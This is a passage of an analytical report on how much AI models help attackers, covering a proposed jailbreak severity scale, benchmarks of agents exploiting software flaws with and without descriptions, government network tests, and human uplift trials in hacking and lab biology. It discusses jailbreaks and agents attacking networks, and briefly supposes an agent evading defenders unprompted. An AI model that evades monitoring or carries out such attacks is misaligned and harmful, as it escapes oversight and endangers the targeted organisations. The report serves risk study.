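The best reply is that the scale grades one jailbreak, so that a developer knows what to fix first. If attackers can get the same exploits from the rival, repairing Fable 5 will barely slow them down, and the new safeguard may get in the way of defenders. Capabilities that spread may also help defenders directly. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice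 later. Log4Shell is a good example, since the scanners that brought its score down to zero also help defenders find and remove the flaw. The argument is weak for the rival's exploit-writing model, because many organisations would need time to repair their systems.

The reply also fails when two developers each use the other's jailbreak to excuse their own. Suppose only two models can write a certain exploit, and both do so only when someone jailbreaks them. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero and neither company has a reason to act. Yet attackers would lose the capability if both companies fixed their models. Counting only the help that other tools give without a jailbreak would solve this. The draft's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", but Anthropic does not say whether a jailbroken model counts as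 one.

When models improve gradually, each jailbreak may show only a small gain over the latest rival models, even if the gains add up to a large one. This is the "boiling frog" problem again. A second score, measured against what was available on a fixed date, would show the total change. The CNAS axes would not show it, because their lowest level of unlocks groups minor capabilities with already available ones, which may be far from minor.

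The same logic affects what Fable 5 refuses. As other models get better at finding flaws, more requests move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one, and Anthropic has less reason to block them. A single developer with weak safeguards could therefore lower the standard for everyone. But keeping the block would do little to stop attackers as long as they could use that developer's model instead.

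### Help that reaches only novices

Capability gain scores are higher when a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", which may undervalue modest help to a very large number of beginners. The other axes partly compensate, because they give more points to the easy, public jailbreaks that beginners can use. In the simplified scale, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 and full marks on the other axes totals 13, while a secret, laborious and narrow technique that helps experts a great deal totals 4. This is a serious problem only if an assessor counts help for novices as no gain at all.

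That decision depends on what counts as already having a tool. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools and information that attackers can access, including public exploit frameworks, which are collections of ready-made attack code. A novice can download such a framework in minutes and still have no idea how to use it. A model that explains the framework adds nothing if the baseline is access, but it may add a lot if the baseline is what the novice could already do with it. For an expert, the two baselines are nearly the same.

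Mitchell's account is compatible with the more generous reading. As he describes the framework, a technique can also be severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. Explaining a public tool to someone who could not otherwise use it would meet that test. Anthropic also reports patterns, from a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, that challenge the assumption that technical sophistication shows how much risk an attacker poses. That finding is about attackers, not jailbreaks, but it is a reason to score help for novices explicitly instead of leaving it to the other axes.

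### Who does the scoring

Anthropic compares its scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to the June outline in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, warns that CVSS has often misled the people who rely on it. A CVSS score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. Security teams now combine it with other measures, such as the estimated chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

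Anthropic's four axes have a similar gap, since none of them records whether attackers are using a jailbreak. The June outline does mention active use in its plan for responding to jailbreaks, where the example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. An assessor could account for active use by raising the final level, but the sum doesn't require it.

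Resilient Cyber also wants scores to reflect what a jailbroken model can access, because a customer-service chatbot poses a different risk from an agent that controls a company's servers. That access matters more when the attacker is targeting the company running the model than when the attacker is using Fable 5 as a tool against somebody else.

The newsletter also objects that developers would maintain the scale that rates their own products. Its author would prefer an independent standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation, and belongs to a team that is building a rival scale there. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, describes a related problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. He says developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.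 A shared scale would give developers and testers the same terms, but a developer that controls the comparison with other tools would still have a great deal of influence over the result. Outsiders could check a score of zero only if they could see the flaws, the list of models tested and the success rates.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style scale, which rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's four. A common industry scale would spare governments from translating between companies' ratings, though it would still belong to the companies whose models it rates.

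## Tests in which the AI is or is not told about the flaw

A researcher can measure how much prior knowledge matters by keeping the AI model and the target the same and changing only what the model is told at the start. In an uninformed run, the model gets a target and a goal. In an informed run, it also gets a description of the flaw, usually the public entry in the CVE catalogue. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) add runs that give the model more detail. The difference in success rates shows how much the information helped that model on those flaws.

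The gap between the informed and uninformed rates does not measure uplift, because no person takes part in the tests. They come closest to doing so for someone who has no hacking skill and lets an agent do all the work. That person would almost never succeed alone, even with the description, so their uplift is about the informed rate if they have the description and the uninformed rate if they don't. An expert could exploit many described flaws without AI, so the informed rate would overstate the expert's uplift.

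### GPT-4 in 2024

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. It covered 15 "one-day" flaws in open-source software, meaning flaws that are public but still present in some systems. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 as a simple agent with a terminal, a web browser and a search tool, and gave it five tries at each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description and one (7%) when not. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence intervals (roughly 60% to 98%, and 0% to 32%) don't overlap.

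GPT-4's difficulty in finding flaws explains only part of its lower success without the description. In the uninformed runs, it identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the description had only pointed to the flaw, GPT-4 should have exploited about four of them. The description may also have helped with the exploit itself, or the search may have left the agent too little room to complete the exploit. Fang and colleagues suspect the latter, because the agent took about 21 actions per run without the description and 24 with it, although the uninformed task was much bigger.

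Memory of the flaws doesn't seem to explain the result. Eleven of them became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those when it had the description.

Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners scored zero, though the scanners could not run on several of the flaws and do not exploit flaws by themselves. For an expert, the saving was mostly money. Fang and colleagues put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for half an hour of a specialist's time. The half hour looks optimistic, because setting up the software and reproducing the exploit for CVE-Bench, a later benchmark, took between 5 and 24 hours of work per flaw.

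The 7% success rate depended heavily on how simple the agent was. *xOffense* (2025), a paper on automated security testing, describes a follow-up in which teams of GPT-4 agents attacked 14 real flaws without being given descriptions of them. They succeeded on 18% in a single try and 42% within five tries. The flaws were different, so these results are not strictly comparable with the 7%, but organising agents into teams seems to have recovered much of what the simpler agent lost by not knowing the flaw.

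### How much a hint gives away

"Informed" means something different in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Least information | More information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench | The web application's address and the goals | The public description of the flaw |
| CyberGym | The program's code | A description, then details of the crash, then the repair |
| AgentCyberRange (web tasks) | The target's address | Which pages have flaws, then the type of each flaw |

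*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Its results section reports that agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws when not told about them and up to 25% when told. Its introduction, however, gives 13% as the best rate for agents that were told. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the original results as at most 10% when not told and 12.5% when told, and notes that a later audit found problems with how the benchmark judged success. On a set of 40, the difference between 10% and 12.5% is one flaw. CVE-Bench is therefore poor evidence for how much telling an agent about a flaw helps.

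An agent called AutoGPT did better without a description of the flaw than with it. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, when it had no description, it sometimes came across a flaw that was easier to exploit than the one described. The benchmark counted any successful attack, so the easier flaw scored just as well. Whatever the exact rates, this suggests that prior knowledge can hold an attacker back by focusing attention on a harder flaw.

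*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The information given to the agent ranged from nothing, through the general type of weakness and the title of the original report, to a full account of the flaw. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited about two-thirds of the flaws when given the full account, but found about one in twenty when given nothing. This gap is much closer to the 2024 result than to CVE-Bench's.

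*CyberGym* (2025) is far larger, with over a thousand tasks. The agent must produce an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one, which is less than a working attack. In the main setting, the agent receives the code and a description that can include the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. Such a description gives more help than those in CVE-Bench, which are often brief and general, so agents there still had to explore a lot after reading them.

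*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a November study of models that anyone can download, used only this main setting. It calls the setting the most realistic of the four because a developer investigating a bug report has the code and the report but not the answer, and it treats the levels that give more information as leaking part of the solution. This fairly describes a developer's position, but attackers may know more. Once an open-source project publishes a fix, an attacker looking for computers that haven't installed it has the information provided in CyberGym's most generous level.

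*AgentCyberRange* (2026) separates knowing where a flaw is from knowing what kind of flaw it is. It also has tasks that begin after a break-in and require the agent to spread through a network. Some of these supply the network's layout, which a former employee might well know but no CVE entry contains.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Telling the AI about the flaw probably helps the strongest models less than it used to, mainly because they now succeed much more often without being told. A model that succeeds 90% of the time without a description can gain at most 10 percentage points from one. In 2024 and 2025, agents that had to find the flaw themselves mostly failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6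 Sol.

Direct evidence would come from testing the same recent model on the same flaws, with and without a description of them. The 2026 results often cover only one of these settings. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench, which *CyberEvolver* includes in its history of the benchmark, covers only the setting without a description, while the November study of open models covers only the setting with one. When success rates in both settings are near the maximum, researchers would also need to compare time and cost, because a description might still shorten a search from two days to an hour.

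An AI that isn't told about a flaw may still have learned about it in training. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. One possible reason for the drop is that the training data included the older flaws or discussions of them. In that case, an "uninformed" run on an old flaw is partly informed. OpenAI rebuilt the test because the old one no longer separated strong models from weak ones, so the newer flaws may also be harder. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

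### A simulated network with an accidental head start

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a test on a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a route for the attacker. The models received an objective, but no login details or description of a flaw. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11; an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

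A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more access than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outer machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). If a model gets through the outer machines with probability q and then completes the rest with probability r, its chance of success from the intended starting point is qr. The test suggests that r is close to 1 for both Astra models on this network, but it provides very little evidence about q. If q were 0.3, a model that succeeded in every run from the inside would succeed in about three in ten from the outside.

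The successes therefore best describe an attacker who can already connect to a company's internal systems, such as a dishonest contractor. The error makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative, since the model failed even with an easier start. The successes are still some evidence that models can find flaws they haven't been told about, because nobody had told them about the error and real networks also contain accidental mistakes. The runs don't show whether the models could have got past the outer defences if those had worked as designed.

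Other conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching, so a failed attempt did not risk getting the attack shut down. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which a member of the public would need to get around. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Zorz notes AISI's view that a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

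Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, but the head start and the missing protection make it hard to say whether the two results conflict.

### Over 100,000 known flaws

These tests fix the target and then measure how much information about it the model needs. Many real attackers can work the other way round, starting with a public flaw and looking for computers that still have it. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German report. Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. According to VulnCheck, attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

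At that rate, attackers would use only about 1,400 of the 100,222 flaws, although anyone can read the descriptions. For most of the flaws, then, knowing that they exist is clearly not what limits attackers. This bears on the dispute over Fable 5, in which both sides gave a lot of weight to whether the flaws were already known.

Exploits are not especially scarce either, which makes it less worrying that GPT-4 could write them for most of the flaws it was told about in the Fang result. In a report on the flaws of 2025, VulnCheck (2026) found that 26% had public exploit code or details by the end of the year, while attackers had used about 1%. Even if every exploited flaw was among that 26%, attackers had not used roughly 96% of the flaws with public exploits or details. One reason is that much of the AI-generated exploit code, according to VulnCheck (2026), does not work or is fake. A more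 general reason is probably that most flaws are of little use to attackers. The software may have few users, the flaw may be hard to reach from outside, or an older flaw may work just as well.

Whether AI helped find a flaw seems to make little difference to whether attackers exploit it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. In July, Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

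The low percentage is only moderately reassuring. It counts flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw in popular software can expose millions of computers. It also includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. If the percentage holds steady while the total number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The total is also an unreliable denominator, because it has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to file flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate this percentage for that reason.

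The percentage also has little bearing on an attacker who wants to get into one particular organisation. That attacker can't pick whichever of 100,000 flaws is most convenient, and the target may have repaired all the useful ones. The attacker is then held back by not knowing of a flaw that the target still has, and a model that can find one without a hint removes that obstacle. The AISI result matters most for attackers of this kind.

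Attackers can also be waiting for flaws to be published. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that VulnCheck listed a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records system, on 8 November. Attackers began exploiting five of them on the company's decoy systems within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attacks used only six of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws that became public that month, along with two older ones. VulnCheck set up the decoys after it had listed the flaws, so they can't show whether any of the attackers already knew about them.

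## Hacking trials with novices, technical users and experts

Researchers have studied how much AI helps people with different levels of hacking skill since at least June 2023. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an experiment from that month in which participants played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. The studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about who gains most, partly because they measured different things. They also cover a period in which AI went from advising hackers to doing the hacking itself.

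### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI. The participants, who ranged from novices to technical users with some cybersecurity background, attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Those with AI used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

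Most of the gains in completion were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If the two skill levels were equally common, each group had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. If about half of them finished, the 95% confidence interval around an 18-point gain would run from roughly −4 to 40 points. The 13-point difference between the two gains would be even less certain, with an interval from about −18 to 44. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that novices gained more, and it does not rule out a large gain for either group.

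The technical participants already knew a fair amount but still got stuck on the harder chains, so they either had several gaps in their knowledge or had one that the chatbots could not fill. In the earlier worked example, the partly informed attacker had one gap and the model filled it.

Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because AI can change who finishes. If AI helped slow participants who would otherwise have given up to finish, their long times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of the benefit.

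The chatbots' safeguards were on. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with a good jailbreak would have lost less time to refusals.

### Getting started and finishing

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the AI gives people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. "Execution" uplift is help with the attack itself, which would raise performance throughout the chain. Technical participants have less to gain from onboarding because they can already get started.

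Onboarding uplift and execution uplift are hard to separate in the results because onboarding changes who reaches the later questions. Suppose 10 of 40 novices without AI pass the first question, and 5 of those 10 pass the second. With AI, the same 10 pass the first question, along with 10 weaker novices. Of these 20, 6 of the stronger novices and 2 of the weaker ones pass the second question. The pass rate on the second question falls from 50% to 40%, although AI helped both groups with it. A trial could therefore find no execution uplift even where some exists.

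An attacker who relies on a chatbot for every step loses that help when the developer closes the account, but one who has learned the basics from it keeps that knowledge. Onboarding may also increase the number of people who keep trying. RAND advises security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers and AI developers to avoid enabling new ones.

### Claude Code on the same challenges

RAND's results were out of date within four weeks of publication. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND's human participants had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

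The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only occasionally, when a process stopped responding. They concluded from this that anyone who could install Claude Code could now complete these challenges, and that chatbots could help with the installation.

This is strong evidence of what the agent can do, but weaker evidence of what novices can do with it, because no novices took part. RAND's researchers knew that each target could be broken into, and they could probably recognise a stalled process more easily than a beginner. But these advantages are small compared with the expertise the challenges used to require, so a novice who restarted the agent whenever it seemed stuck would probably do nearly as well.

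In one case, a model found and built on progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. The cost of that run therefore understates the cost of starting from nothing. An organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may likewise leave the next attacker's agent much of what it needs, even if that attacker knows nothing about the earlier attack.

### When the agent supplies the skill

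Suppose an agent completes an attack 90% of the time, no matter who runs it. The table shows how much each attacker from the earlier worked example would gain.

| Attacker | Unaided chance | Gain from help with one step | Gain from an agent that does everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.899 |
| Partly informed attacker | 0.081 | 0.648 | 0.819 |
| Expert | 0.729 | 0 | 0.171 |

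Unlike help with a single step, an agent that carries out the whole attack gives the novice the largest gain, though only slightly larger than the partly informed attacker's. All three attackers end up with the same chance of success, so prior knowledge affects only how much each one gains.

RAND's two studies can't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from replacing chatbots with an agent, because both changed at once. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, come closer to separating the two effects. They studied 41 people, nearly all university students, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, in which competitors break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. The participants had an assistant running on three Claude models, and the researchers gave the same models to four agent programs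 that worked without people.

The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code, running on the older Sonnet 4.5, would have come third. The human teams had access to the same models, so much of their disadvantage probably came from how they used them. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and some had more flexible tools. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as the best agent's score fell to 1,100 with Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three.

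Many participants in effect acted as part of an agent, running the assistant's commands and adding little except delay. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, the typical user returned the output 23 seconds later, and users rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions.

The better users told the assistant more about what they suspected, what they had noticed and which errors had come up, so it was less likely to pursue a bad idea. Participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. But the study measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a person had solved with AI, so some of this difference may be due to hacking skill.

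Participants who repeatedly handed the same challenge to the AI succeeded only 13% of the time, so retrying did little to make up for a lack of skill. They usually stayed in the same conversation, where each new attempt carried over mistakes from the last. A hundred such attempts are therefore much less likely to produce a success than a hundred independent ones.

Safeguards also affected inexperienced users more. People with little or no AI experience were about half of the participants, but their conversations contained 91% of the refusals. If RAND's novices were also refused more often, refusals may have reduced their measured uplift more than the technical participants'. Tang and colleagues' agents did not run into the same problem, and an agent that plans its own steps depends less on how well its user phrases a request.

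An attacker can also replace some skill with money. When AISI tested seven models on simulated networks, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) increased progress by up to 59%. Using the larger budget required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

Results from a much larger contest suggest that these changes have already reached beginners. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, examined six years of picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's hacking competition for students. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time entrants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026 nearly half did. The top fifty teams all solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools people used, but they infer from the timing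 and size of the change that AI was the main cause. Changes in the challenges could explain part of the increase.

Some work still depends heavily on the user's expertise. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) reported that organisations testing the most capable hacking models still needed people to direct them and check their findings. Contests leave out much of this work, because finding the hidden text proves that an attack succeeded. A company looking for flaws in its own software gets a list of possible problems and has to work out which are real. A criminal who only wants to get into a system is more like a contestant, because getting in is usually proof enough.

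### Targets that nobody defends

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders, meaning people or systems that can notice an attack and stop it. Neither the RAND challenges nor the AISI network that the two Astra models beat in December had any. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, calls that network the institute's most difficult to date.

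In a trial without defenders, a clumsy attack that eventually works counts the same as a careful one. Suppose that each action on a defended network has an independent 1% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. An AI agent that takes 200 actions would go unnoticed about 13% of the time. If a skilled user can point the agent towards a likely route and cut the number of actions to 40, it would go unnoticed about 67% of the time, or five times as often.

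The picoCTF records contain some evidence that agents run by students are easy to notice. Some agents scanned the contest's systems automatically or submitted wrong answers faster than anyone could type, and the organisers disqualified some of the entrants. However, those students had little reason to hide, and an attacker could tell an agent to avoid detection. A better agent might do so without being told, and the user's skill would then again matter less.

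Many real systems also have nobody monitoring them. "Script kiddies", attackers who rely on other people's tools, used to need someone else's code even to exploit a known flaw. Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude Code can write and run that code on request, and they think novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. The tests without defenders are fairly realistic for such systems, but much less so for a bank with a full-time security team, which may also be using AI.

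### Novices and experts reading unfamiliar code

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malware. Basque, Doria and colleagues presented *Decompiling the Synergy* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each participant examined two programs, one with AI and one without, in a crossover design. Participants could read the code but not run it, and had to explain in writing how to retrieve a hidden flag. Two graders gave each explanation up to 8 points, and the researchers divided the score by the time taken.

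AI raised the novices' average from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded averages. Novices with AI did about as well on this measure as experts did with or without it. The experts' average rose slightly with AI, but the change was not statistically significant.

Points per minute is an odd measure of danger because it can rank a fast attacker above a slower one who gets much closer to a working attack. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes scores 0.1, while someone who earns 7 points in 90 minutes scores less than 0.08. Across both rounds, novices averaged only about 3 of the 8 points. They had caught up with the experts in how fast they understood the code, but that does not mean they could complete the same attacks.

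AI also seems to have helped some novices enormously and others very little, a difference the average hides. Five of the ten best performers with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten worst. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02. If the five novices in the top ten scored at that group's average, they produced about half of all the novices' points per minute.

These novices had two years of experience on average, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used AI for reverse engineering. They resemble partly informed attackers more than people starting from nothing, so the doubling may be evidence that AI helps people who know the basics but lack fluency.

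Participants also needed little skill at prompting, because the researchers built six one-click functions into the software, such as summarising a piece of code or renaming its variables. About 95% of the 1,517 requests to the AI used these functions instead of the chat window. That may be why previous AI experience made no detectable difference here, whereas it was associated with much better results in Tang and colleagues' contest.

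On average, the experts' gains and losses with AI roughly cancelled out. They spent much less time on standard algorithms, which the models recognised easily, but at least three times as long on two custom pieces of code. False leads also slowed participants down. Three reported a flaw that the AI had invented, and each spent more than twice the average time on that code.

The paper found misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 written explanations, but half came from people working without AI. It therefore does not support the summary by EURECOM, a research institute involved in the study, which states that the AI's suggestions sent people after false ideas in about 20% of sessions. EURECOM's comparison with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more useful. In that trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they could use early-2025 AI tools, largely because they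 had to check and correct the output. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so they are weak evidence about how much experts gain today.

### Hack The Box's 1,078 teams

A November 2025 competition seems to show the reverse for experts. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 that worked without AI. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges.

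| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to without | Speed with AI, relative to without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Strong teams therefore gained mostly in speed. Weaker teams with AI solved more challenges than weaker teams without it, but they were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, according to Hack The Box's web article on the results. The overall speed figure is uncertain. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI teams were "marginally slower on average". Neither this article nor Hack The Box's briefing explains why their figures differ, but the briefing uses median times, so a few very slow AI teams might be the reason.

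The ratio of 3.2 also depends heavily on challenges that few people solved, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 40% and 1% of the time, the ratios are 1.25 and 5. Their average is about 3.1, although AI teams solve only about a third more challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the company reports average solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without.

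A larger problem is that teams chose whether to use AI. Setting up an agent takes effort, so the AI teams may have been more committed or more skilled from the start. More than half of the teams without AI solved nothing, and some may have opened one challenge and left. A later Hack The Box brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, found registered agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 in a 2026 competition. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the better results. Good teams may have adopted them sooner.

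Rank is also a poor measure of prior knowledge because AI helps determine it. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could finish in the top 5% and count as elite. If the company ranked all the teams together, the top 5% had similar results by definition, which would make the AI advantage look smaller among them. If it ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of AI teams included only six.

Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, and its briefing recommends that companies train their staff in both security and the use of AI agents. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the claim that AI is most valuable in expert hands, though it does not make the figures wrong.

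### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies scored tasks differently. Basque and colleagues gave partial credit for understanding a program, so a novice's partial progress counted as a gain. For its completion figures, RAND counted only people who reached the end of a chain. The same help could therefore double a score in the Basque study without changing RAND's completion rate.

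In both studies, chatbots helped most at the start of a task. RAND found the largest gains for novices on the first questions of a chain. Basque and colleagues found that AI was most useful when someone first looked at a piece of code, and nine of the ten best AI users made all their requests at that point. AI of that generation was good at getting people started, and those who already knew how to start had less to gain.

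Whether a trial can detect a group's gains also depends on what it measures. The best human team in Hack The Box's contest solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team, so AI could have improved only the human team's speed. A weak team may look slower if AI lets it attempt harder challenges that it would otherwise have skipped. The Hack The Box figures suggest that AI may help weak teams mainly by letting them solve more challenges and strong teams mainly by saving them time.

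This does not fully explain the gap, because points per minute would have shown a large increase in the experts' speed, and Basque and colleagues did not find one. The most likely reason for the rest is the difference in tools. Their experts had models from around 2024 that explained code one piece at a time, while Hack The Box's teams had agents from late 2025 that could do much of the work. Self-selection probably widened the gap, since the fastest AI teams may have been fast already. The published results do not show how much each factor contributed.

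Researchers could measure how uplift varies with skill by randomly giving agents to half of the teams at each skill level. Until someone does this with current agents and professional hackers, the evidence about experts will be weaker than the evidence about novices. RAND's trial deliberately focused on people below expert level, so even the results for its technical participants reveal little about how much a professional attacker would gain.

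## The eight-week laboratory trial with beginners

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but someone who wants to make a virus still has to do the laboratory work by hand. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest test of whether AI helps beginners with that work. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and let half of them use the best AI models then available. Only nine people finished the whole workflow, four with AI and five without.

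### Goals, materials and no instructions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 77 people in the AI group and 76 in an internet-only group. It ran from 26 June to 22 August, in 39 four-hour sessions. To count as a novice, a person could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some theory but had hardly worked at a bench.

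The workflow modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins throughout. Its three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants also did a pipetting exercise at the start and a measurement task towards the end. The researchers gave them goals, equipment and materials, some of which were irrelevant, but no instructions. Participants could retry as often as they liked, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

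All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The AI group could then use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so refusals probably hid less uplift here than in RAND's hacking trial. The other group had search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, but the researchers blocked all AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The trial therefore measured how much AI as a whole added to the internet, rather than how much one new model would add to rival models.

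The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

### Success by task

Most of the figures below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
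| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The gain in growing cells came closest. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so one significant result could be luck.

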